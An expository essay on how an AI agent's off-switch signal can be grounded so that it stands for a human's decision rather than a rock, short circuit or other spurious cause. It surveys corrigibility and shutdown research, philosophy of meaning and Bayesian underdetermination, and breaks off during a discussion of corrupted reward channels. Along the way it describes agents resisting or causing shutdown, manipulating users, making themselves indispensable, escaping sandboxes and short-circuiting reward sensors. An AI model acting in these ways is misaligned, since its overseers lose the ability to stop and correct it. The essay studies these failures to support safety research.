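# Grounding an off-switch signal: how an agent can tell a button press from a rock falling on the button

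## The off-switch question and the assumption behind it

An off switch lets people stop an artificial agent while it is working. On a simple machine, the switch cuts the power directly. Research on more capable agents usually assumes instead that a button sends a signal to the agent's computer as data, and the agent then shuts itself down. Such an agent might be able to disable the button or talk people out of pressing it. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that stops when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Most work on this problem concerns the agent's incentives. The signal poses a separate difficulty, because the same 1 on the wire can come from a person who wants the agent to stop or from a rock that fell on the button.

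In 2021 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Koen Holtman, a researcher with a background in safety engineering, argued online about how designers could specify an off-switch signal for an agent. Holtman's 2019 paper had described a safety layer for agents of any level of ability and proved that the layer gave them certain properties. Turner objected that such proofs assume the designers can already read the agent's picture of the world and point to the part that means "someone has pressed the shutdown button". He thought that nobody knew how to do this reliably. Holtman replied that engineers routinely pick out a simple binary input, such as a stop button, in the agents they build today. Turner granted that, but asked him to suppose that the off switch is only a channel that carries a 0 or a 1 at each time step. He then asked how a designer would get AIXI, a theoretical agent with nearly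 ideal powers of prediction, to pick out the worlds in which humans are pressing the button rather than those in which a rock fell on it.

Holtman answered that, in his design, any press of the button should stop the agent, whether a person or a rock caused it. He did not trust a learned "human or rock" classifier to work in every future emergency, and he preferred to accept that a falling rock might occasionally stop the agent unnecessarily.

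For part of this exchange, Holtman and Turner were talking about different things. Holtman was right that an engineer can find the bit, because it sits at a known address in the agent's computer. The value that arrives there, 0 or 1, is the *reading*. Turner was asking about the *press event*, the event in the world that the designers want the reading to stand for, such as a person pressing the button to stop the agent. A *spurious press* is a reading of 1 that the press event did not cause.

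### Why Turner chose AIXI

An agent's observations are the data that reach it, such as camera images, text and the reading from the off switch. Its world model is its internal account of how the world produces those observations and responds to its actions. Much of what a world model describes never appears directly in the data. A doctor sees a fever and infers an infection; in a statistical model of the patient, the infection would be a latent variable, a quantity inferred from observations but never observed. For an agent with an off switch, the press event is at best a latent variable. A utility function assigns a number to each way things might go, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. The utility term at issue here is the part of that function that depends on the off switch.

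AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, drops those that its observations contradict, and maximises expected reward. No real computer could run it. It is useful in this argument because if a designer's difficulty persists even with AIXI, we can't expect a smarter agent to resolve it.

The problem does seem to persist. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is in effect a program that takes actions as input and outputs observations. One program might simulate a laboratory where an engineer's finger presses a button, and another the same laboratory with a falling rock. Neither program contains labels for these objects. A designer who wanted a utility term about fingers would have to specify which patterns of bits, in which of infinitely many programs, amount to a person pressing a button. Standard AIXI has no place for such a term, since its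 reward arrives along with its observations, but Turner was imagining that it was given a utility function. The general name for this difficulty is symbol grounding, the question of what makes an internal symbol or variable stand for one particular thing in the world.

Turner thought AIXI was, if anything, an easier case than real systems, because the systems companies are likely to build would be far messier inside. Holtman had thought Turner was worried about agents that rebuild their own reasoning from the ground up, and had advised against building them. Turner replied that an ordinary off switch already raises the problem. They also disagreed about how much testing in a controlled environment could help.

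### How formal models represent the button

The standard model comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and uses shutdown as a small test case. The agent first takes an action a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent receives one observation o from a finite set O. The model stipulates that observations in a subset of O, named Press, indicate that the button has gone down. The agent then takes a second action, a₂.

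The programmers have two utility functions to hand. One, Uₙ, is their imperfect first attempt at writing down what they want done. The other, Uₛ, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
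4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises Uₙ.

The obvious combination uses Uₙ when o is outside Press and Uₛ when o is inside it. This goes wrong if the two cases are worth different amounts. Soares and colleagues prove that when shutdown pays too little the agent will accept a cost to make a press less likely, and that when it pays too much the agent will accept a cost to make one more likely. The repair they examine is an indifference method, a correction that leaves the agent nothing to gain or lose from a press:

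U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if o ∉ Press
U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o ∈ Press

where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | o ∉ Press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | o ∈ Press; a₁].

The correction f adds what the agent would have expected to get without a press and subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. The expected value is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, for any a₁.

The five requirements refer to a button, while the function refers to observations. This makes no difference in the model, because only the programmers' choice and the agent's own interference affect whether o is in Press. It matters if a rock can fall on the button, because the resulting reading of 1 is also in Press and the agent shuts down. The corrected agent also has no reason to guard against rocks, because it will not give up any Uₙ-value merely to change the probability of Press, and building a fence around the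 button would sacrifice some.

One of the paper's own examples depends on the same feature. The agent observes a coin toss as well as the state of the button, and Uₙ is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "no press" can only happen together with heads. Because the corrected agent values everything by the no-press case, its expected utility is then 10, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues correctly present this as a violation of the third requirement. But the arm also works only because a press by the agent's own machinery counts as Press, just as a programmer's press would. If U depended instead on whether the programmers decided to press, the arm would gain the agent nothing, since the coin would still come up tails half the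 time in the cases without such a decision. The underlying fault would remain, because the agent could still arrange to behave so badly after tails that the programmers really did want to stop it, a route the paper also describes.

The paper presents its model as a toy and not as an off switch for a real agent. It says the assumption that programmers could write down Uₛ is unrealistic, and it discusses at some length how hard it is to define shutting down for an agent that is, say, halfway through constructing a building. It includes no comparable caveat about Press.

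Later work has mostly kept the assumption, sometimes in a stronger form. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines a shutdownable agent as one that shuts down when people want it to, and introduces the button as a means to that end. If the button is "always operational and within our control", and the agent always responds to it, then the agent is shutdownable. This is correct, but such an agent could still shut down when nobody wanted it to.

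Thornley's first theorem makes even less allowance for a falling rock, because it assumes that humans have total control over the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice changes the probabilities of two possible next states, pressed and unpressed. A press automatically shuts the agent down at once, so the agent never has to interpret a signal. This simplification is reasonable because Thornley wants to prove that an agent with a preference about the outcome will, under some mild-looking conditions, reliably act to get the outcome it prefers. He does run into a grounding problem elsewhere. He argues that training an agent to dislike manipulating its button would be hard to rely on, partly because "button manipulation" looks like a complex concept. "Button press" may be simpler, but a version that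 excludes rocks, children and short circuits is not obviously simple either.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, comes closest to including the uncertainty. The agent sees only an observation, not the true state of the world, and holds a probability distribution over hidden states. It can act at once, shut itself off, or wait for approval, and if it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. The game defines that reply as the human's move, so it has no case where a rock produces the signal.

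A separate utility term that protects the off switch depends on the hidden state. Nayebi defines a feature of the state that equals 1 exactly when waiting and then receiving OFF would lead to shutdown, and he penalises the agent for changing the expected value of that feature relative to doing nothing. The agent may be unsure whether its switch works, but the meaning of "works" is fixed because the designer wrote the feature as a function of the state. His robustness theorem for learned utilities also relies on this fixed meaning. It bounds the probability of unsafe behaviour in terms of the largest gap, over all possible histories, between the learned utility and the intended one. A learned term that tracked the wrong feature could match the intended one in every ordinary history and be far off in the few where the two features differ, and the bound would then guarantee very little. Nayebi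 does not claim a finished solution for current language models, and he names learning these terms well as a natural next step.

Definitions that don't mention a button still rely on a similar assumption. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, require an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This assumes the agent can distinguish the overseer's instructions from things that resemble them. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, defines corrigible goals as goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. Designating a channel is easy, but a signal that arrives through it may still come from the wrong source.

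In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request. He argues that a sensible agent would take a human's request as evidence that carrying on is probably more dangerous than it had thought, and that many agents would then prefer to stop. A falling rock is no evidence that anyone foresees a catastrophe, so an agent of this kind would have to work out where a signal came from before it could learn anything from it. A design that responds only to the button's reading does not require this step.

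### Inference and reference

The phrase "telling a button press from a rock" mixes two separate problems. The inference problem is what caused a particular reading, given everything the agent has observed. The reference problem is which variable the utility term depends on.

Better inference does not correct a mistake in what the off-switch signal refers to. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent picks its last action by maximising U(a₁, o, a₂) after observing o, and this choice involves no probabilities. Suppose the agent has a camera and is certain that a rock is on the button. If Press, the set of observations that count as a button press, still contains every observation in which the button reads 1, the agent stops exactly as it would have for a person, because its knowledge about the rock does not affect the choice. The designers could restrict Press to observations in which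 the camera also shows a hand, but Press would then depend on a camera image, which can also be wrong.

It also isn't enough for the agent to understand what its designers meant. Soares and colleagues argue, about goals in general, that an agent can be intelligent enough to realise that its programmers intended a different goal and still have every incentive to keep the one it has. They describe an agent that is uncertain about its utility function but whose programmers have told it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The agent would learn only about this badly specified quantity, for example by investigating whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

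The opposite failure is less serious. If an agent's utility term does depend on the press event, but the agent mistakes a child at the console for an operator, it has made an ordinary factual error. More evidence can correct that error, and the agent has a reason to seek it.

Turner's question is mostly about reference. He chose AIXI, which gives the designer about as much inference as anyone could ask for, and still asked how the designer would specify which worlds count. Holtman's answer settles reference by making the stop depend on the reading, so the agent doesn't need to infer what caused the reading. How much of a drawback this is depends on what the designers wanted the button to mean. If they wanted the agent to stop whenever the button goes down, a rock falling on it should count as a press.

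## Choosing which event counts as a press

An operator watching an agent judges that it should stop and decides to stop it. She pushes the button, it goes down, and an electrical contact closes. The voltage on a wire changes, and the agent's computer stores a 1. "The button was pressed" can refer to any of these steps. To an engineer reading a log, it means that the computer stored a 1. To a technician testing the switch with a meter, it means that the contact closed, and to someone standing in the room, it means that the button went down. An accident investigator who asks why the button was pressed wants to know about the operator's decision and the judgement behind it.

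Normally each step in the chain causes the next, so the designers have to say which step counts as a press only when something can enter the chain partway along. In the table below, the judgement and the decision must belong to someone with the authority to stop the agent, but the hand can be anybody's. The short circuit occurs in the wire, and the remote command arrives over a network and sets the bit in software.

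| Case | Judgement that the agent should stop | Decision to stop it | Hand pushes button | Button goes down | Contact closes | Voltage changes | Bit becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary press | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock falls on the button | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Child presses it | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Short circuit | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
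| Operator presses under threat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Operator's hand slips | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Remote command | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Agent presses it with a robot arm | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every row ends in a 1, so the bit doesn't distinguish between these cases. Requiring the contact to close rules out the short circuit, but has the drawback of also ruling out the remote command. Requiring a human hand excludes the rock and the robot arm, but not the child or the operator who slips. Requiring the decision excludes the child and the slip, and allows the remote command again. Only requiring the judgement excludes the operator who is acting under threat.

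Designers may not want to go that far. An operator who disagrees with her manager's order to stop the agent, but carries it out, has the same row as the operator under threat. And if the judgement alone counts, the press event has already happened when an operator thinks the agent should stop but is still walking to the button.

The rock and the robot arm have identical rows, so a designer who wants to treat them differently has to consider what started the chain of events. If an agent persuades its operator to press the button, that press has a yes in every column, just like an ordinary press. Causes also matter when a rock lands on the button just as the operator decides to press it, because her decision has occurred but didn't produce the reading.

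Links higher up the causal chain exclude more of the unwanted cases but are harder to observe. A technician can test the contact with a meter but can't directly observe a decision in someone's head.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The operator unlocks a secret key, say with a card, and her device uses it to sign a stop command. The agent's computer checks the signature with a matching public key. A rock, a short circuit or a child without the card can't produce a valid command, while an authorised person can send one from anywhere. If each command also carries a counter, the computer can reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again. The signature helps only if the key is kept away from the button, because a button that signs automatically would also sign when a rock lands on it.

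A valid signature shows only that someone or something used the key. The operator may have signed under threat, by hitting the wrong control, or because an agent talked them into it. A thief or an agent that obtained the key could also have signed. Requiring a signature can also cause missed stops, in which the agent fails to stop although someone has tried to stop it for good reason. For example, a bystander who sees the agent doing damage but has no key can't stop it.

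### What makes a variable stand for a press

Choosing a link on paper doesn't connect anything inside the agent to it. A programmer can name a variable "operator decided", but the name only helps people who read the code. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols in a machine could have meaning that doesn't depend on people interpreting them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead the learner only to more symbols.

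An off switch's wire connects its symbol to the world, but it connects the symbol to every link in the chain at once, so it doesn't pick out which link the symbol refers to. Harnad considered the more general claim that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". He thought it greatly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to.

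His own proposal builds symbols from sensory input. The system first keeps analogue copies of this input, which it uses to judge how alike two inputs are. It then learns to filter the copies, keeping only the features that reliably separate members of a category from anything it might confuse with them, such as horses from mules and donkeys. The simplest symbols are names for these categories. For an off switch, this would mean training a detector on camera images to tell when an operator, rather than a rock or a child, has pushed the button down. An agent that receives only the reading has no such features to learn. Even a very good detector might have learned to recognise only images that look like presses, rather than presses themselves, because its features belong to the camera image.

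Off-switch designers can also settle for less than Harnad wanted. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his aim as representations that are meaningful independently of any outside interpreter. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) objects that the traditional problem can amount to deciding in advance that engineers will fail. Designers can supply the switch's meaning themselves, as long as the agent's behaviour depends on the right event.

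### Press or rock, press or voltage

Causal theories of mental content try to explain what a thought is about by what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a problem with this approach. Dogs cause the internal state that is supposed to mean "dog", but so do foxes in bad light. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox", and someone who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. The best-known version of this problem is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, a reading of 1 on the off-switch signal means "press or rock", so a reading caused by a falling rock is not an error.

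The distance problem, which philosophers call the distality problem, is to explain why a state is about one cause in a single causal chain and not another. A dog causes an image on the retina, and the image causes an internal state. Why is the state about the dog and not the image? Similarly, why is the off switch's reading about the press and not the voltage?

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined whether probabilities alone could solve both problems. Two of their candidate theories fail. On the first, a state means whatever is most probable given that state. Suppose that operators cause 90 of every 100 readings of 1 and rocks cause the other 10. The probability of a press given a 1 is 0.9, but the probability of "press or rock" is 1, so on this theory the reading means "press or rock".

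On a rival theory, a state means whatever makes that state most probable. Suppose that an operator's press produces the voltage 99 times in 100, that a rock, which often lands off-centre, produces it half the time, and that the computer registers the voltage 999 times in 1,000. The probabilities of a 1 are then:

- given a press: 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989
- given a rock: 0.5 × 0.999, or about 0.5
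- given "press or rock": about 0.90
- given the voltage: 0.999

The press now scores higher than both the rock and "press or rock", but the voltage scores higher than the press. This happens whenever a press affects the reading only through the voltage and sometimes fails to produce it. Roche and Sober considered eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none solved both problems, though they think one possible response to this result has some promise. On any of these theories, then, how often each cause occurs with a reading of 1 is not enough to make that reading mean "press".

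Fred Dretske added a history of learning to explain how a state can be wrong. In one of his examples, a short circuit makes a doorbell ring. The ring doesn't indicate that anyone is pressing the button, although people designed it to indicate that. He proposed that a creature's state can acquire the function of indicating dogs during a training period, when the creature learns to use the state and only real dogs set it off. A fox that sets it off later causes an error. Designers could likewise commission an off switch in a closed room where only operators touch the button, and treat any signal a rock causes later as an error.

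Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. He also pointed out that a fox would have set off the state during training if one had appeared. The training therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as it fits "dog", and only the teacher's intention favours "dog". This is a serious objection to a theory that aims to explain meaning without assuming any. Designers can appeal to their own intentions, but an agent trained in a room without rocks has still seen nothing that favours "press" over "press or rock".

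Under Fodor's alternative, asymmetric dependence, a state means "press" if presses cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because presses do. At first this suits the button well. If the designers disconnected the button so that presses no longer set the bit, rocks would no longer set it either. If they fitted a guard that kept rocks off but let fingers through, presses would still set it. The rocks' effect depends on the presses' effect but not the reverse, so by this test the reading means "press".

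The short circuit is a counterexample, because it sets the bit whether or not presses do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Aizawa raised the same objection about electrodes in a brain. The voltage is also a problem. If someone cuts the wire next to the button, a voltage further along still sets the bit, but if the voltage stops setting the bit, presses stop setting it too. By Fodor's own test, the reading then means "voltage". Fodor discussed this difficulty himself in the case of sensory images.

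Ruth Millikan's approach depends on what a mechanism is for. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains that theories of this kind usually define a trait's function as the effect that explains its selection, so the function of salivary glands is to secrete saliva. A signal represents the state of affairs it was selected to signal. Engineers also select switches, keeping the ones that output 1 when an operator presses the button, so a 1 caused by a falling rock is a false alarm.

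The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are too indeterminate to give a state one definite content. Rabbits with neurons that fire at dogs survive better, but the same neurons fire at things that look like dogs. Millikan and Karen Neander replied that the dogs explain the rabbits' success, because dogs eat rabbits and lookalikes don't. Similarly, a switch is worth having because of operators' decisions, not falling rocks. But Nicholas Agar answered that, by this reasoning, the best explanation mentions predators with certain characteristics rather than dogs. The same argument applies to the off switch, which is worth having because agents sometimes do damage, so perhaps the reading means "the agent is doing damage" rather than "the operator has decided to stop the agent". An appeal to function excludes the rock, but the designers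 still have to choose whether the reading refers to the button press, the operator's decision or the danger.

Daniel Dennett thought that what a machine detects depends on what people use it for, and that there is no deeper fact to find. He described a soft-drink machine with a detector that accepts US quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. The detector is unchanged and goes into the same internal state as before, but because people now use it for a different purpose, that state counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a fake. The same applies to an off switch. If someone bolted an identical button to the floor of a loading bay to detect fallen objects, a rock landing on it would count as a correct detection and a finger press as a false one.

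Fodor accepted that machines get their meaning from people, but objected when Dennett said much the same about human minds. That dispute doesn't affect the switch. The coin detector behaves identically in both countries. Its owners' purpose determines which coins are mistakes, but doesn't make the detector reject them. Likewise, even if designers declare that their switch stands for an operator's decision, the agent will keep stopping for rocks unless they build in a way to tell the two apart.

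### A definition that starts from the request

Carey and Everitt put the event near the human end of the chain. Their model runs from the agent's first decision, D₁, to the human's request, H, then to the agent's second decision, D₂, to shutdown, S, and to the human's utility, U. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate the user at D₁ so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window at D₂ after the user has asked.

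They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that H is set to 0 from outside, whatever its value would otherwise have been. The agent must then be certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever E[U] < E[U with S = 0], given the information the human has. In other words, the human asks whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping.
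- **Caution:** E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to stop it.

Such an agent benefits the human, in the sense that E[U] ≥ 0. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping is worth at least 0.

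The definition doesn't mention a button or a reading. A falling rock is not a request, so it doesn't set H to 0, and obedience doesn't restrict what the agent does next. Obedience rules out missed stops but allows false stops, in which the agent stops although the press event didn't occur. An agent that stopped on every reading of 1 would satisfy obedience as long as every request produced that reading. An operator's slip is harder to classify, because it counts as a request if H records what she sent but not if H records what she meant to send. Vigilance also covers an agent that talks its operator out of pressing, a case the table leaves out.

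Carey and Everitt also define a shutdown-aligned agent, which stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, given what the human knows, whether or not anyone has asked. This moves the press event back from the request to the human's judgement that the agent should stop, or even to the facts that would justify that judgement. Such an agent can stop at the right times and still leave people with no control over it. In the chatbot example, one manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still stops when it should because it has worked out what the user values. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the agent would give them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

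Carey and Everitt acknowledge limits to shutdown instructability. Vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. The definition also requires constant supervision. It applies to an agent together with a particular human, so the same agent might qualify with an attentive operator but not with a tired one. Obedience doesn't involve the utility function, but it still requires the agent to understand what shutdown is.

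### A button for the agent to press

If an agent pressed its own off switch, that press would normally count as spurious. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent's own press is the event that counts. The agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that limit what a program can reach, with a simple virtual button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as its makers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that an agent capable enough to worry them can get out and press the button. For example, they might open the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits a particular public website. An agent that gained unrestricted web access would then use it to shut itself down, while a less capable agent would pursue its secondary goal.

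A virtual button can't be pressed by a rock or a child, but Conitzer still has to decide what the agent's goal refers to. If the goal is to press the button, the agent may find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources to press it many more times. If the goal is to be shut down, the agent may find some other way, such as blowing up the world. He suggests that the goal could be to "press the button and thereby shut itself down". This is stricter than either goal alone because it requires both events and a causal connection between them. Designers of an ordinary off switch could similarly count a press only when an operator's decision causes the reading. The agent's world model would then need something that corresponds to "thereby" as well as to "decision".

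Conitzer also gives an informal proof that developers who follow the scheme will never create a dangerous AI, and he describes its assumptions as rather strong. The proof assumes that agents become able to escape the inner sandbox at a level of capability below any dangerous one, and that developers test an agent between those two levels before they try anything stronger. It also assumes that this agent immediately gets out and presses the button, and that the developers then stop building stronger ones. Assuming that the agent will press the button also assumes that its goal refers to the right event. The scheme responds only to capability, so an operator who wants to stop an agent too weak to escape the inner sandbox still needs an ordinary off switch.

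## What a one-bit signal can tell the agent

Suppose the designers define the press event as a person pressing the button to stop the agent. If the agent then receives a 1, how confident should it be that a person pressed the button?

How much the agent can learn from a 1 depends on how often each cause produces it. Suppose people press the button on 1 day in 1,000, and objects or faults close the contact on 1 day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, the agent will receive about ten 1s from people and one from something else, so the probability that a person caused any given 1 is 10/11, or about 0.91. In a workshop where spurious presses are ten times as common, the agent will receive about ten 1s from each source over the same period, and the probability falls to 0.50, even if the button and wire are identical.

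A camera pointed at the button would help. Suppose its software reports a hand in 95% of human presses and 2% of spurious ones. In the first workshop, a reading of 1 gives odds of 10 to 1 that a person pressed the button. A report of a hand is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 times as likely after a human press as after a spurious one, so it raises the odds to 475 to 1. If the camera reports no hand, the agent multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.98, which lowers them to about 1 to 2.

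| Evidence | Probability of a person, spurious presses on 1 day in 10,000 | Probability of a person, spurious presses on 1 day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of 1 alone | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Reading of 1, camera reports a hand | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Reading of 1, camera reports no hand | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In the first workshop, people cause about a third of the presses where no hand is visible. Whether an agent should stop when the probability of a human press is 0.34 depends on how bad it would be to ignore a person's press and how bad it would be to stop when nobody pressed the button.

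### Sensors that fail together

A second camera whose errors were independent of the first's would multiply the odds by 47.5 again, to about 22,600 to 1. But two cameras in one room may well run the same software. Suppose this software mistakes a fallen work glove for a hand, and this flaw fools both cameras at once in 1.5% of spurious presses, which is three quarters of each camera's 2% error rate. When both cameras report a hand, the odds are then only about 600 to 1, compared with 475 to 1 for one camera. Adding more cameras with the same flaw could never raise the odds above 667 to 1, because the flaw would still fool all of them in 1.5% of spurious presses.

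The camera is less useful if it shares a fault with the button. Suppose power surges cause half of all spurious presses, and each surge also makes the camera replay an old frame that shows a hand. The camera then shows a hand after 51% of spurious presses, so seeing a hand raises the probability that a person pressed the button from 0.91 to only 0.95. A technician who tested the camera by dropping rocks on the button would still measure an error rate of 2%, and an agent that relied on this figure would put the probability at 0.998.

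### Hypotheses that no observation can separate

These calculations took the rates as given, but an agent that receives only the reading can't learn them. By counting, it could discover that a 1 arrives on about 11 days in 10,000, but not how many of those eleven come from people. Perhaps people cause ten and rocks cause one, or the other way round. Any given sequence of readings is equally probable under both hypotheses. If the agent starts out thinking the first is three times as likely as the second, it will still think so after a thousand years of readings, and it will still put the probability that a 1 came from a person at about 0.70.

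This is a case of underdetermination, in which the available data fit several hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simpler example. If you know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you can rule out six oranges, but they might have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

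For an agent, the precise version involves its actions as well as its observations. Let h be a history of both, and let L_M(h) be the probability that hypothesis M gives to the observations in h, given the actions in h. By Bayes' rule, for two hypotheses M and M′:

posterior odds = prior odds × L_M(h) / L_M′(h)

The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if L_M(h) = L_M′(h) for every history h, whatever the agent does. The likelihood ratio L_M(h)/L_M′(h) is then always 1, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves this for environments that a finite automaton can describe, simply by cancelling the two equal factors. The proof assumes that the agent gave both hypotheses nonzero prior probability, that it updates by Bayes' rule, and that the history is possible under both.

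Evidence usually distinguishes between hypotheses better than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a theorem showing that, as evidence accumulates, false hypotheses very probably end up with a probability close to 0. That can happen only if the true hypothesis and its rivals make different predictions about the evidence.

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data so far from theories that share all their observable consequences, which is a much stronger condition. He argues that theories that meet only the weaker condition need not be equally well supported. The two hypotheses about people and rocks are tied only while the agent has nothing but the reading. With the camera added, it should report a hand after about 87% of readings of 1 if people cause most of them, and after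 about 10% if rocks do. Five readings of 1 would probably be enough to tell which hypothesis is right, but at this rate they would take about twelve years to arrive.

Two hypotheses can also fit an agent's evidence equally well only because of how the agent behaves. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. She can never learn from her records whether lateness persists into the next period, however many she keeps, but she could test this by sending one shipment straight after a late delivery. An agent can even visit every state of the environment without getting the evidence it needs. In another of their examples, an agent can wait or run, and only running would reveal whether an earlier cue still affects the environment. If the agent always waits, it passes through every state but learns nothing about whether the cue still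 has an effect.

An agent that shuts down at every reading of 1 can't observe what happens after the button is pressed. A person might explain why they pressed it, and a rock would not, but the agent would have to keep running after a 1 to observe the difference, which the off switch is supposed to prevent. The designers could instead log what caused each press and give the agent the log when they restart it.

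Murjani and Patel also provide an algorithm that takes two models and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and either certifies that data from that policy can never separate the models or outputs an action that would separate them. Its results matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. However, it needs both models written out in full, and deciding the question for a whole class of unstated hypotheses remains an open problem.

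### How AIXI breaks a tie

When two hypotheses predict the same observations, AIXI gives more weight to the simpler one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a version of AIXI in which a hypothesis ν has prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. If one hypothesis can be described in 20 fewer bits than an equivalent rival, AIXI gives it about a million times as much weight, and no observation will change that ratio.

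If AIXI received only the off-switch signal, the hypothesis it gave the most weight would probably include neither people nor rocks. A program that outputs a 1 at random on 11 days in 10,000 is far shorter than one that simulates a laboratory, and it predicts the readings equally well. If AIXI also received camera images and text, it would favour programs with people in them, since a random bit generator can't predict images of an engineer walking across a room. Even then, two hypotheses could agree on everything the camera will ever record but disagree about whether the operator meant to press the button or slipped.

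It may still be rational to prefer the simpler hypothesis. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* discusses the view that prior probabilities carry weight of their own because they express judgements of plausibility or explanatory merit, but notes that it faces many challenges. Even if simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, that doesn't make them more likely to be about the event the designers had in mind. A voltage on a wire takes fewer bits to describe than an operator's decision to stop an agent, and K(ν) doesn't depend on which of them the designers care about.

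Simplicity also depends on the programming language in which AIXI measures it. Changing the language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed number of bits. In ordinary prediction this causes only a limited number of extra errors, because evidence eventually outweighs the difference. No such evidence exists in a tie, so a language with a short expression for "person" could permanently reverse AIXI's preference.

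Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of language can also control what AIXI does. For any computable policy, such as never looking at what is on the button, they construct a prior that assigns a high weight to a world that seems normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, it observes the same things as in an ordinary world, so its belief in the punishing world never changes. With one setting of their construction, the agent remains 99% sure of the punishment and keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. The proof assumes bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations. Leike and Hutter consider the languages in their proofs unnatural but add that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

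Extra exploration can help the agent tell a button press from a falling rock. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly picks a hypothesis according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually look at the button. Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent with good guarantees has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also can't distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions whatever the agent does.

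### When the signal is wrong in the same way every time

A sensor with random errors becomes more useful with repetition, because the errors average out. This doesn't work for a sensor that is wrong in the same circumstances every time. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this problem for agents that learn from reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. In each state s of the world there is a true reward R(s), but the agent observes

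R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state the observed reward is always 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is.

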